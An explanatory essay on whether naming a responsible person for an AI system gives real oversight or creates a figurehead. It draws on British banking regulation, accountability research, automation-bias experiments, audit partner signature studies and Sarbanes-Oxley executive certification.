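# Named Responsible Persons for AI Systems: Real Oversight or Figureheads

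## What a named responsible person is and how naming is meant to work

A named responsible person is an individual whom a law, regulator or organisation identifies by name as answerable for a system, activity or decision. Banks and airlines have had such people for decades, and the practice is now spreading to artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee AI systems in high-risk uses. Some large companies have also made senior appointments. HSBC and Deloitte's British firm each announced a first chief AI officer in the first half of 2026, according to BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026). BSI is the British standards body, and it sells training in AI governance.

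If an AI system has a named responsible person, investigators know whom to question when it does harm. It is harder to say whether naming someone makes harm less likely, because that depends on what the person knows, what they can do about it, and whether anyone will ever question them about it.

### Responsibility, answerability, liability and authority

Suppose the boiler in a block of flats leaks carbon monoxide. The caretaker must inspect it every month. The managing agent has to explain at the residents' meeting what went wrong. The company that owns the building pays whatever compensation a court orders. The only person who could have shut the boiler down and bought a new one works in the owner's finance office and has never seen the boiler.

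In ordinary speech, any of the four might be called "responsible" for the leak. The caretaker has responsibility for a task, a duty to do something. The agent has answerability, which means being expected to explain and justify its decisions to someone else. The owner has legal liability, or exposure to penalties and orders to pay. The finance office has authority, the recognised power to decide. Putting the caretaker's name on the boiler-room door would not transfer any of these from one person to another.

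The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a related point in 1968 with a story about a sea captain who lost his ship. The captain held the winter storms responsible, but the courts held him responsible for criminal negligence and for the loss of life and property. The encyclopedia article *Responsibility* explains that Hart used the story to separate four senses of the word: the duties of a role, the causing of an event, liability, and the capacity to be held responsible at all. Cane's *Role Responsibility* (2016) argues that role responsibility, at least in public institutions, rests on authority and power rather than on a person's physical and mental capacities. Extending this to company roles is an inference, but if he is right, an organisation that gives someone the duties of a role without its powers has removed the basis for holding that person responsible.

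Being answerable takes more than being named. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a person or body such as a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars disagree about whether possible consequences belong in the definition, but Bovens includes them because they distinguish being held to account from merely volunteering information. Publishing information does not meet his definition, since nobody in particular has to examine it.

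### Four kinds of role

An accountable executive is a senior manager who answers for an area and should control the money and staff needed to run it safely. The finance chief of a British bank is one. HSBC's chief AI officer may be the AI equivalent, but the title alone does not establish that its holder answers for harm. BSI notes that companies typically create such posts to drive AI strategy and speed up adoption.

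A safety or compliance officer checks and challenges an activity that others run. A bank's head of compliance does this for its traders and sales staff. In a hospital, a clinical safety officer may watch for declining performance in an AI tool that reads head scans. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this example in its framework for human oversight.

A signatory signs to certify that a document, product or decision meets a standard. Examples are the engineer who signs an aircraft back into service after maintenance and the person who signs a provider's declaration that a high-risk AI system conforms to the EU's AI Act.

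A human overseer watches a system in use and corrects or stops it. Operators in a nuclear control room have this job, as did the safety driver of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

Within this range, people with more power tend to know less about the system. The executive has a budget but may never see the system run, while the overseer who watches it has no budget and perhaps only a few seconds to act.

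### The argument for naming

The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards set out the reasoning for naming responsible individuals in *Changing banking for good* (2013). By then, public support for the country's banks had peaked at £133 billion in cash after the financial crisis, and a further scandal had broken over the manipulation of Libor, a benchmark interest rate. The Commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame in two ways. First, executives knew that nobody would punish them for what they could not see, and "promptly donned the blindfolds". Second, they made decisions collectively, and if everyone had been party to a decision, no individual could be blamed for it. The Commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects did it.

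The British case for naming responsible people begins with a register of names that did very little. Under the Approved Persons Regime, regulators already vetted and registered the people who held important posts. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards judged that this had produced a "largely illusory impression of regulatory control", because nobody had given the people on the register meaningful responsibilities. HM Treasury, in *The Government’s response to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* (2013), accepted that the regime had failed.

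The Commission's remedy was to assign every key activity and risk in a bank to a specific senior person, who would formally accept responsibility for it. Boards and committees could still make decisions and managers could still delegate, but that person would remain responsible. The Commission argued that everyone can easily disown responsibility when it is spread too thinly, and that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Regulators later built the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) on this argument.

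The Commission gave two purposes for the change. Clear duties should make a bank better run, and they should give regulators someone to act against when things go wrong. A regulator with a name on file can achieve the second purpose without the first, because it can punish a particular manager even though the bank may be run as badly as before.

One objection to naming a responsible person is that large organisations make decisions collectively, so attributing a decision to one person is a fiction. The Commission replied that formal responsibilities should follow "the realities of power and influence within a bank" and reflect the way its committees work. That seems right in principle, but it depends heavily on who sets out those responsibilities. The Commission initially left that job to the banks, which know who holds power but may have reasons to assign responsibility to someone else.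 Regulators would issue guidelines and could act against firms that ignored them. The Commission expected the new rules for individuals to contribute to better standards, but not to fix banking by themselves.

### Five links

Naming a person changes what happens, and not just who gets blamed, only if that person knows the duty, expects to answer for it, learns what is going on, can change it, and will lose something by not trying.

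People in a large organisation may not know which duties are theirs, because hazards turn up between departments and each department can honestly believe that another is dealing with them. When that happens, nobody acts, even though nobody has knowingly neglected a duty. The Commission wanted formal acceptance of duties for this reason. It also wanted every departing senior manager to write a handover certificate explaining how they had exercised their responsibilities and what issues their successor should know about. With AI, responsibility can also be unclear between companies. One firm may train a model, another adapt it and a third offer it to customers, and BSI reports that companies which depend on outside suppliers can struggle to identify where responsibility starts and ends.

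A manager who knows the duty but expects no questions about it can neglect it without consequence, and the role is then a formality. Before 2013 British regulators seldom took action against senior bankers, even after several banks had failed. For managers to expect questions, a particular person or body must have the standing to insist on answers, which is the role of Bovens's forum. If a chief AI officer reports only to the executive whose product launch the officer might delay, that executive is a poor forum.

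In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators knew their duty and had the power to act, but they lacked accurate information. Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full throughout. Believing that too much water was flowing, they shut off pumps that the automatic system had correctly started, which made things worse. In the banks, information failed because some executives preferred not to know and some of the people who best understood the risks had no route to the board. Better instruments would have helped the operators, whereas the executives needed a reason to find out about the risks.

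The power to change things is the part of a named person's role that organisations can most easily leave out, because a title is easier to give than a veto. Gaube and colleagues write that intervention depends on an overseer who understands when action is necessary and has the control to carry it out. They warn that poorly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". Before the crisis, banks had many risk, compliance and audit officers, but the Commission found that they lacked the status to challenge front-line staff effectively. A person in that position can describe a danger accurately and still be unable to prevent it. Overseers also need time. One who has formal power to reject any output of an AI system, but must review a thousand outputs in a morning, has very little power in practice.

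Finally, the person must have something to lose. The Commission described banking as "a one-way bet" in which bankers won a great deal or slightly less, while taxpayers and others covered the losses. Bovens counts public questioning in front of television cameras and the collapse of a reputation as consequences, so the loss does not have to come from a court. With nothing to lose, a person who knows about a danger and could stop it may reasonably decide that doing so is not worth the trouble.

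The condition is that people lose something if they do not *try* to prevent harm, rather than whenever harm occurs. The Commission proposed that after a serious failure senior managers should have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent it. Penalizing every bad outcome, regardless of effort, would give careful people a reason to refuse the job and everyone else a reason to hide bad news. Even the milder British regime raised some concern before it began that senior posts would become less attractive to outsiders, according to *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

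Strengthening the fifth link can also weaken the third. If regulators can punish managers only for what they knew, heavier penalties give managers more reason to avoid learning about problems. This is why the Commission wanted to shift the burden of proof to managers. A manager who has to show reasonable steps cannot do so just by showing that nobody reported a problem.

### Figureheads and crumple zones

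A figurehead is a named person who has the title, and perhaps a job description and a seat at the right meetings, but lacks the power, information, time or independence to change what happens. The Commission described such arrangements in banks as "Potemkin villages", which gave the appearance of control without the substance. A figurehead can be worse than a vacancy, because regulators and colleagues are less vigilant when they believe someone is watching.

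The other failure is the moral crumple zone, Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system and the more distant people who designed it or set the conditions of its use.

The same person can be a figurehead before an accident and a crumple zone after it. An overseer with no effective means of stopping a system reassures everyone until the accident, then takes the blame. But a person can also be one without the other. A senior figurehead may leave with reputation and pension intact, as many bankers did, and a control-room operator may become a crumple zone without having held a grand title. Anyone can spot a figurehead in advance by asking what the named person could stop and with whose permission, but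 a crumple zone becomes visible only when people start assigning blame.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

Governments tend to create these roles after disasters, so comparing an industry's behaviour before and after is a poor test of whether the roles work. Behaviour would probably improve for a while anyway, since everyone is frightened and the worst offenders have gone. Governments also make many other changes at the same time. HM Treasury's 2013 list includes new financial regulators, a ring-fence around ordinary deposits, the regulation of Libor, a new criminal offence for misleading statements about it, and plans to let banks defer bonuses for up to ten years. If British banks behaved better in 2019 than in 2006, any of these could be the cause.

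Comparing countries or companies is not much easier. The PRA could not compare the SMCR with several years of experience abroad, because Britain had been among the first to adopt such a regime. Companies that name someone responsible for AI also differ from those that don't in other ways that matter. BSI reports that 63% of the older organisations in its figures had a dedicated person or team for AI compliance, compared with 41% of those less than five years old. If the older firms had fewer AI failures, their age and money might explain it just as well as the appointment. BSI, which has a commercial interest in the subject, finds little evidence that any one arrangement is best at preventing failures.

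The PRA surveyed 140 firms, as well as individual senior managers and its own supervisors, and most of the managers thought that behaviour had improved. These answers are useful, but the respondents work under the regime or enforce it, and few of them would gain by calling it useless. On executive pay, where firms keep more concrete records, the PRA could see that banks adjusted pay after bad events, but it could not tell how much the SMCR had contributed beyond the separate rules on pay.

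The greatest difficulty in testing whether naming works is that averted harm leaves no record. A safety officer who blocks a flawed launch causes a delay and annoys colleagues, but nobody records the accident that was avoided. Counts of recorded incidents can also mislead, because a conscientious officer who looks harder will find more of them. The catastrophes that people most want these roles to prevent are too rare for counts to be useful. The Commission said that the financial-stability reforms of its day would remain untested until the next crisis, and the same is true of naming. The individual steps by which naming is meant to prevent harm are easier to study than its overall effect. Experimenters can tell half of a group that they will have to explain their decisions, then compare how well the two halves decide. After an accident, investigators can establish who had the power to stop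 the work and whether they had ever used it.

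## Whether being answerable, or signing, changes judgement

Psychologists have run experiments on the effects of answerability since the early 1980s. Philip Tetlock, who designed many of them, told Beck (2017) in an interview that answerability almost always changes how people decide, but not always for the better. He described answerability as a matter of "who must answer to whom for what under what ground rules".

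### The ground rules

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked people for their views on contested political issues and varied what participants knew about the person they would have to answer to. People who knew that person's politics shifted their own views toward them, which takes little thought. People who did not know weighed more sides of the question. Those who stated a position before writing down their thoughts about it put most of their effort into defending it.

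Someone who expects questions from a well-informed stranger tries to anticipate the stranger's objections and looks especially hard at evidence that doesn't fit what they already think. Tetlock calls this careful response pre-emptive self-criticism.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that only quite specialised kinds of answerability make people think more carefully. People must learn that they will have to answer for their decision before they form an opinion. They should not know what the audience thinks, but should believe that it is well informed, wants accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. The audience should also judge how they reached the decision rather than how it turned out. Without these conditions, people can take the easier option of telling a manager what the manager wants to hear, bluffing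 an ignorant questioner, or looking for reasons to support what they have already done.

Thinking harder does not always produce better decisions. In some experiments, people had to predict a student's grades from one useful fact, such as hours of study, along with irrelevant details about the student's life. Those who expected to justify their predictions gave the irrelevant details more weight, apparently because they were trying to use everything they had been told. Answerability also does little to prevent errors that come from ignorance, such as not knowing why small samples mislead.

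The advice to judge people on process is less secure than the rest. It is appealing because a person judged only on results may stick with a failing project in the hope that it will vindicate them. But a person judged only on process can follow the approved steps while the results get worse. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2014), a review by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, covers blind spots in the research as well as the benefits. In a later ten-month forecasting tournament, forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their method, although the second group was better at sharing what it knew. The case for judging process seems stronger for someone responsible for preventing a rare disaster, because they may go a whole career without finding out whether they were right, while forecasters find out soon.

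Few named responsible people work under Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. A chief AI officer usually knows what the chief executive hopes to hear about a product launch, which invites conformity. An investigator who arrives after an accident questions people about decisions they cannot take back, which invites self-justification. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted senior bankers to be judged on whether they had taken all reasonable steps. That test comes closer to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions because it concerns process and the bankers know about it in advance.

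Working managers seem to respond to this kind of pressure much as the theory predicts. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy in which staff from several agencies took part. Answerability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

### Checking a machine's work

The experiments most relevant to human overseers of AI concern automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for oneself. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how strong this bias can be. Eighty students did a simulated flight task in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when gauges went into the red or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do.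 The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were.

The aid gave no warning on six of the hundred events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Nearly a quarter followed all six. Students did this even though they knew the aid made mistakes, and their average estimate of its accuracy, about 82%, was below the true figure of 94%. Students with the aid still got more of the hundred events right, so removing it would have made their overall performance worse.

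Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tested whether answerability would help. They again gave students a simulated flight task with an imperfect aid. They told different groups that they would afterwards have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their responses, their speed, or how well they tracked the target. A comparison group did not have to justify anything. Students who answered for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions, but those who answered for speed or tracking did not show this benefit.

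A company might tell the people who review an AI system's decisions that they are answerable for the quality of those decisions, but question them every week about how many they reviewed. On this evidence, the weekly questions would matter more than the job description.

Professionals were harder to influence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, ran parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. In both groups, people who felt answerable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But in a later account of the pilots' results, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported that telling pilots they were answerable had made no significant difference to their performance. The pilots who did better were those who said afterwards that they had felt answerable.

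Being answerable may lead pilots to check their instruments more once they feel responsible. Or conscientious pilots may both check their instruments and feel responsible for them, without the feeling causing the checking. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The experimenter's instruction may also have added little, because pilots already answer to an airline and a licensing authority and risk their own lives when they fly.

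A later experiment with students had results closer to those of the first. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?* tested 52 undergraduates, who had to identify friends and enemies in a simulated combat task using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not if they were answerable. The sample is small. Students in a laboratory also have little else at stake, so the experiment probably shows answerability at its most effective.

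### Signing as a prompt to be honest

A signature might work even if nobody ever questions the signer, by reminding them to be honest. The best-known evidence for this was Shu, Mazar and colleagues' *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2012). In one experiment, people solved puzzles for money and reported their own scores on a form like a tax return. The paper stated that 37% overstated their scores if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of the form, against 79% if they signed at the bottom and 64% if they did not sign. In another, customers of a car insurer reported how far they had driven, and those who signed first apparently reported about 10% more miles, even though this could raise their premiums.

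Government agencies began moving their signature boxes. Then Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), including all five original authors, published *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*. They ran five experiments on variants of the idea, with 4,559 participants, and a direct repeat of the original laboratory test, with 1,785. Signing first made no difference in any of them. They also noticed that the insurer's two groups of drivers had recorded very different mileages before the experiment began, which random assignment should have prevented.

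In 2021 Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. Real mileages bunch around a typical figure and tail off, but those in the data were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000 miles, with none above that. Later that year the journal retracted the 2012 paper. In 2023 the bloggers reported signs of tampering in one of the laboratory experiments too.

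The failed replications are better evidence about signing than the retraction. A fabricated dataset leaves open whether an effect exists, but replications with more than 6,000 participants make it unlikely that signing first does much. They do not settle whether signing is better than not signing, because they mainly tested where on the page the signature goes. Even in the original figures, the ordinary signature at the end of a form did worse than no signature. The experiments also did not test signatures that expose someone to questions, lawsuits or prison. The best evidence on those comes from accounting.

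### Naming the partner who leads an audit

When a listed company publishes its annual accounts, an outside accounting firm examines them and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. One partner in the firm leads the work. Some countries long required that partner to sign the opinion personally, while others required only the firm's name. Several countries have changed their rules since 2000, so researchers can compare the same job with and without a named individual.

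Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they infer it from the company's accounts. A common measure is discretionary accruals. Accruals are entries for income or costs that have not yet turned into cash, and the discretionary part is what a statistical model cannot explain by the nature of the company's business. Large discretionary accruals suggest that managers are distorting reported profits and the auditor is allowing it.

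Britain required audit partners to sign in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared the first year of signatures with the year before, and British companies with matched ones in the United States and other European countries. Discretionary accruals fell, and fewer companies landed just above an earnings target, a common sign of manipulation. Auditors qualified their opinions more often, meaning they put reservations about the accounts in writing. Investors could also learn more from reported earnings, so auditors had not merely become more cautious. Audit fees also rose.

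This is the strongest evidence that a personal signature improves work, but the rule came in during a financial crisis, which may also have affected the accounts. The foreign comparisons account for this only if the crisis affected British and foreign accounts in much the same way.

Evidence from the Netherlands is less encouraging. The country had no tradition of personal signatures before it introduced them under a European directive, and Britain, which had not yet done so, served as the comparison. The Dutch analysis used several measures of audit quality and found no substantial change, and tests of its statistical power suggested that it had not missed an economically important effect. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this finding with the British improvement.

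### Why two American studies disagree

In 2009 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States, suggested having partners personally sign audit opinions. It argued that "the act of signing itself" could make them feel more accountable. The large accounting firms objected that partners were already accountable enough and that signatures would expose them to more lawsuits. After two weaker proposals, the board adopted Rule 3211 in 2015. Under the rule, the firm still signs the opinion and names the partner on a separate document, Form AP. The firm has 35 days to file the form, and the board publishes the names on its website. The rule took effect on January 31, 2017.

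Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality rose, fees rose and audits finished sooner in the first year of the rule requiring audit partners to be identified. Cunningham and colleagues examined the same rule over nearly the same months and found almost no effect they could attribute to it. Chan Li, who worked with Cunningham on that study, had also co-written the favourable British one.

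The explanation is that the two teams made different comparisons. Burke and colleagues compared companies' audits in the first year of the rule with those of the year before, so they could not separate the rule's effect from that of anything else that changed at the time. Cunningham and colleagues began in the same way and also found lower discretionary accruals, a lower predicted risk of misstatement and higher fees, but more apparently wrong opinions on companies' internal controls. They then checked whether the same changes had happened where the rule had made no difference.

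For comparison, the researchers needed companies that the rule had not affected. Some large companies already introduced their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and put the recording online, so Form AP revealed nothing new. The researchers found 167 such companies by searching company websites by hand. A second comparison group was companies whose auditors had signed their reports in the seven months before the rule took effect. Suppose that a quality score rises by five points both at companies with newly named partners and at companies whose partners were already public. A before-and-after comparison would show a gain of five points, but a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the control group's change, would show no gain.

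Cunningham and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the newly named partners and the control groups on eight of nine measures of quality. The measures included discretionary accruals, asset write-downs and how often companies exactly met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. On the ninth measure, companies with newly named partners became quicker to report bad news than good. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the companies that had already disclosed their partner, but not relative to the other control group.

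The researchers could not rule out an effect, but they could put limits on its size. In the British study, discretionary accruals fell by 0.041 relative to the comparison companies. In one of the American comparisons, the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. Any average improvement in the United States was therefore probably less than half as large as the British one. Accruals did show some signs of improving at companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of being sued.

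The American result covers only the first year, and the rule might take longer to have an effect, since investors can now follow a partner's record from one company to the next. *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit Quality?* (2021) extended the comparison to three years on either side of the rule. It reached a favourable conclusion based on gains within the United States, but those gains were not statistically significant when compared with British companies, whose auditors had been signing throughout. The first-year studies show the same pattern, and the comparison with a control group deserves more weight.

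### More caution, and more false alarms

Auditors who doubt that a company will survive the coming year add a going-concern warning to their report. Abbott, Boland and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting*, found that auditors issued more of these warnings after Rule 3211, and that more of them were false alarms, about companies that did not fail. A false alarm can harm a company, because banks may refuse to lend to it, which can hasten the bankruptcy the auditor feared.

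A named partner has good reason to behave this way. If a company collapses without a warning, people will ask who led the audit, but a company that survives an unnecessary warning attracts much less attention. Cunningham and colleagues' single positive result, quicker reporting of bad news, also suggests that naming people made them more cautious, though whether they became more accurate is unclear.

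However, a new accounting standard on how managers disclose doubts about their company's survival took effect at around the same time and may have caused the rise in warnings. Cunningham and colleagues left going-concern opinions out of their own measures for that reason. The false alarms are therefore weaker evidence of defensive behaviour than they first appear.

### Chief executives who certify the accounts

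After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and finance chief to personally certify its annual and quarterly reports. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls. They must state that they designed controls to bring important information to them, evaluated whether those controls work, and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

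Section 906 adds a shorter certificate with criminal penalties. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years, or up to twenty if the act was wilful.

The statements about controls are more demanding than the statement about the accounts, because a chief executive who must declare that information reaches them has a reason to find out whether it does. If they had to declare only that the figures are fair to the best of their knowledge, they would have a reason to know little.

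The Act does not require sub-certification, but many companies use it because no chief executive can check the thousands of entries behind a set of accounts. The head of each division signs an internal statement about that division's figures and controls, usually after collecting similar statements from managers and accountants further down. At best, companies use these statements to ask the people who know, every quarter, whether the figures and controls are sound. But people can also end up signing only because someone below them has signed. The person at the top can then use a subordinate's false statement in their own defence, as evidence that they were deceived.

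One study found that investors responded to the first certificates, and another found no sign that they did. In June 2002, a month before the Act became law, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, ordered the heads of nearly 950 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied the banks in this group and found that their shares gained when executives certified. She took this as a sign that investors learned something from certification, which is plausible for banks because outsiders find their loans hard to value. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?*, looked at companies across industries and found no unusual movement in prices or trading, whether executives had certified or not. They concluded that investors could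 already tell the companies apart.

Company accounts are a better guide than share prices to what executives did, because share prices measure what investors believed. Lobo and Zhou (2006), in *Did conservatism in financial reporting increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, found lower discretionary accruals after the Act and quicker recognition of losses than of gains. This fits the idea that executives grew careful once they had to sign. But it is a before-and-after comparison, the method that gave a misleading result for Rule 3211, and it is even less reliable for 2002, when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, Congress created the PCAOB, and executives saw their peers leave court in handcuffs. Any of these could have made accounts more conservative even without the signing requirement.

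Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to face trial over the new certificates. He had founded HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals that overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. The case against him looked very strong, because all five people who had served as finance chief under him pleaded guilty and testified against him. Scrushy argued that they had carried out the fraud and hidden it from him. In June 2005 a jury in Birmingham, Alabama acquitted him on every count.

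The verdict showed a limit of certification. Certifying a false report is a crime only if the signer knows it is false, so prosecutors still have to prove what the signer knew, much as they did before the Act. A signature shows who vouched for the accounts but is poor evidence of what that person had read or been told. However, the verdict was only one jury's judgement of the witnesses, and a civil court later ordered Scrushy to pay shareholders about $2.9 billion.

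The certificate did affect Weston Smith, one of HealthSouth's finance chiefs. He testified that he had balked at certifying the accounts in August 2002 because of the new law, but his colleagues persuaded him to sign. The following March he went to federal prosecutors, and the fraud was exposed. Smith knew that the accounts were false and had been going along with the fraud. Being required to sign made him hesitate, but it did not give him enough support to refuse.

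### What the signature adds

Before 2017, the PCAOB already inspected American audit partners' work and could punish them personally, investors could sue, and their own firms reviewed what they did. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that naming the partners may have changed so little because it added little accountability. The commercial pilots who ignored the experimenters' instructions may be similar. British partners faced less risk of lawsuits, since Britain did not allow the class actions that American auditors fear, so signing could add more accountability there. The Dutch result doesn't obviously fit this explanation, and three countries are too few to test it.

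The American rule also removed the signature. Steven Harris, a board member, had wanted partners to sign the report and called Form AP a "compromise". Investor groups complained that a name in a separate filing would not create the same sense of accountability. They may have been right, but the American studies cannot test this because no American partner had to sign. The British study cannot separate the effect of signing from that of the publicity that came with it.

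The students' results suggest that being answerable improves judgement more when a signer has not had to answer to anyone before. An engineer who signs off an AI system's safety tests, in a company where nobody has ever asked engineers to defend such tests, may be closer to those students than to an audit partner. But the students knew they would be questioned, and a signature in a file creates that expectation only if someone reads it and comes back with questions. Few people seem to have looked up audit partners' names at first, even though the names are public. Cunningham and colleagues cite early market data that showed no significant trading around the filing of Form AP, although they also cite an experiment in which investors avoided a company whose audit partner had worked on another company's faulty accounts.

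Naming a responsible person may also weaken the organisation's own controls. Lee and Levine (2020), in *Audit partner identification and audit quality*, built a mathematical model of an accounting firm that chooses how much to spend on quality control. In their model, naming the partner gives that partner more reason to do careful work but can give the firm less reason to maintain its controls, and overall audit quality can fall. Which effect is stronger depends on how closely an outside regulator is watching. The result is theoretical and uses no data from real firms, but a company that appoints someone to sign for its AI systems could face the same temptation to spend less on the testing that person relies on.

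## Assigning responsibilities to managers: the British senior managers regime

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) is broader than audit sign-off, in which a partner's name covers one opinion on one set of accounts. It requires a bank to divide the running of its whole business among named people and tell its regulators who has which part. The regime took effect at British banks in March 2016, fully covered insurers from December 2018, and reached most other financial firms a year later. The PRA runs it jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

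### How the regime works

The regime starts with a list of jobs called senior management functions. They include chief executive, head of finance, head of operations, and chair of the board or of its audit, risk or pay committee. One person may hold several. To fill one of these jobs, a firm must first satisfy itself that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound, and must ask relevant employers from the past six years for references. It then applies to one or both regulators for approval.

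Outright refusals are rare. In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications and interviewed only about 5% of candidates, and it had never formally rejected anyone. Firms withdrew 98 applications that year, some probably because they expected a refusal, but the figures do not separate those from cases where the candidate changed their mind.

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what that person answers for. Some duties come with the job. The finance chief, for instance, manages the firm's financial resources and reports on them to the board. Regulators also publish a list of prescribed responsibilities, such as whistleblowing, outsourcing and the firm's culture, that the firm must give to somebody. Two of these concern the regime itself, so a senior manager must answer for whether the firm applies the rules about senior managers.

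The firm also draws up a responsibilities map, which shows how all its managers and committees fit together. Suppose a bank's head of lending answers for loans and its head of technology answers for computer systems, but neither manager's statement covers the software that decides who gets a loan. Each statement could look complete by itself, but a supervisor who also has the map is more likely to notice the gap.

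Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and make sure it follows the rules. They can delegate the work, but they have to choose suitable people and supervise them. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the size and complexity of the firm.

A much larger group of staff below the senior managers could do serious harm, such as traders and some salespeople. The firm certifies every year that they are fit for their jobs, without needing the regulators' approval. Basic conduct rules cover almost everyone else. The regime was meant to let regulators scrutinise fewer people more closely. Under the old regime, they had approved close to 14,800 people for the PRA's categories of role, whereas by 2020 there were about 7,850 PRA senior management functions.

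### Who has to prove what

Parliament at first accepted the Parliamentary Commission's proposal to put the burden of proof on managers. Under the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, if a bank broke a rule, the senior manager in charge of the area where the breach occurred would be guilty of misconduct unless they could show they had done what they reasonably could to prevent it.

This provision never took effect. The government announced in October 2015 that it would drop the provision, and the Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 replaced it with a "duty of responsibility". The regulator now has to prove that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

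The statement of responsibilities makes the second of these fairly easy to prove, but the third is much harder. If a manager's files contain no sign that they ever asked about a risk, the regulator has to show, under the present law, that a reasonable manager would have asked. The original plan would have counted the missing record against the manager and required them to explain it.

The change has some merit. A careful manager with poor records could have lost a case under the original plan, so everyone would have had a reason to spend time building a file. Some of this happened anyway. A few firms told the PRA that they had grown more cautious partly because they did not know how much they were expected to document.

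A decade after the regime began, regulators had brought no cases under the duty of responsibility, according to *The King's Speech*, a Mondaq commentary on the government's plans for the regime. They have relied on the conduct rules instead.

### What the 2020 evaluation found

The PRA surveyed 140 firms, and 120 replied. Among the senior managers who answered, 94% thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96% of the firms' governance teams. Fewer senior managers, 83%, saw an improvement in their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues. The others may already have been careful, and it is also easier to agree that an industry has improved than to identify changes in one's own work.

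The answers about particular practices are more informative. Some 94% of firms said the regime had improved handovers between managers, but only 47% said it had improved whistleblowing procedures. The Commission had specifically asked for better handovers, and it is easy to see whether a handover has taken place.

About 70% of the PRA's own supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. After meetings with a bank, supervisors increasingly wrote to ask which senior manager would deal with each risk they had identified.

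These findings are weak evidence that banks became safer, and the PRA itself advised caution. One half of the survey went to the senior manager who oversaw the regime within the firm and the other half to the team that ran it, so both were being asked whether their own work had been worthwhile. Even honest answers about behaviour don't show whether banks became safer, since a manager can feel far more accountable while the bank keeps making the same bad loans.

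Junior staff may be better judges than senior managers of whether those managers take responsibility, because they are not assessing themselves. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees each year whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But the survey covered a wider range of staff over time, and comparing the two years cannot show whether the figure was already rising before the regime began.

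A better test would use records of complaints, losses or rule-breaking. The regime reached different parts of the industry in different years, so researchers could compare banks after 2016 with firms that it did not yet cover. This method changed the findings on American audit partners. The comparison would be less clean here, because insurers had a partial version of the regime in the meantime and asset managers are not much like banks.

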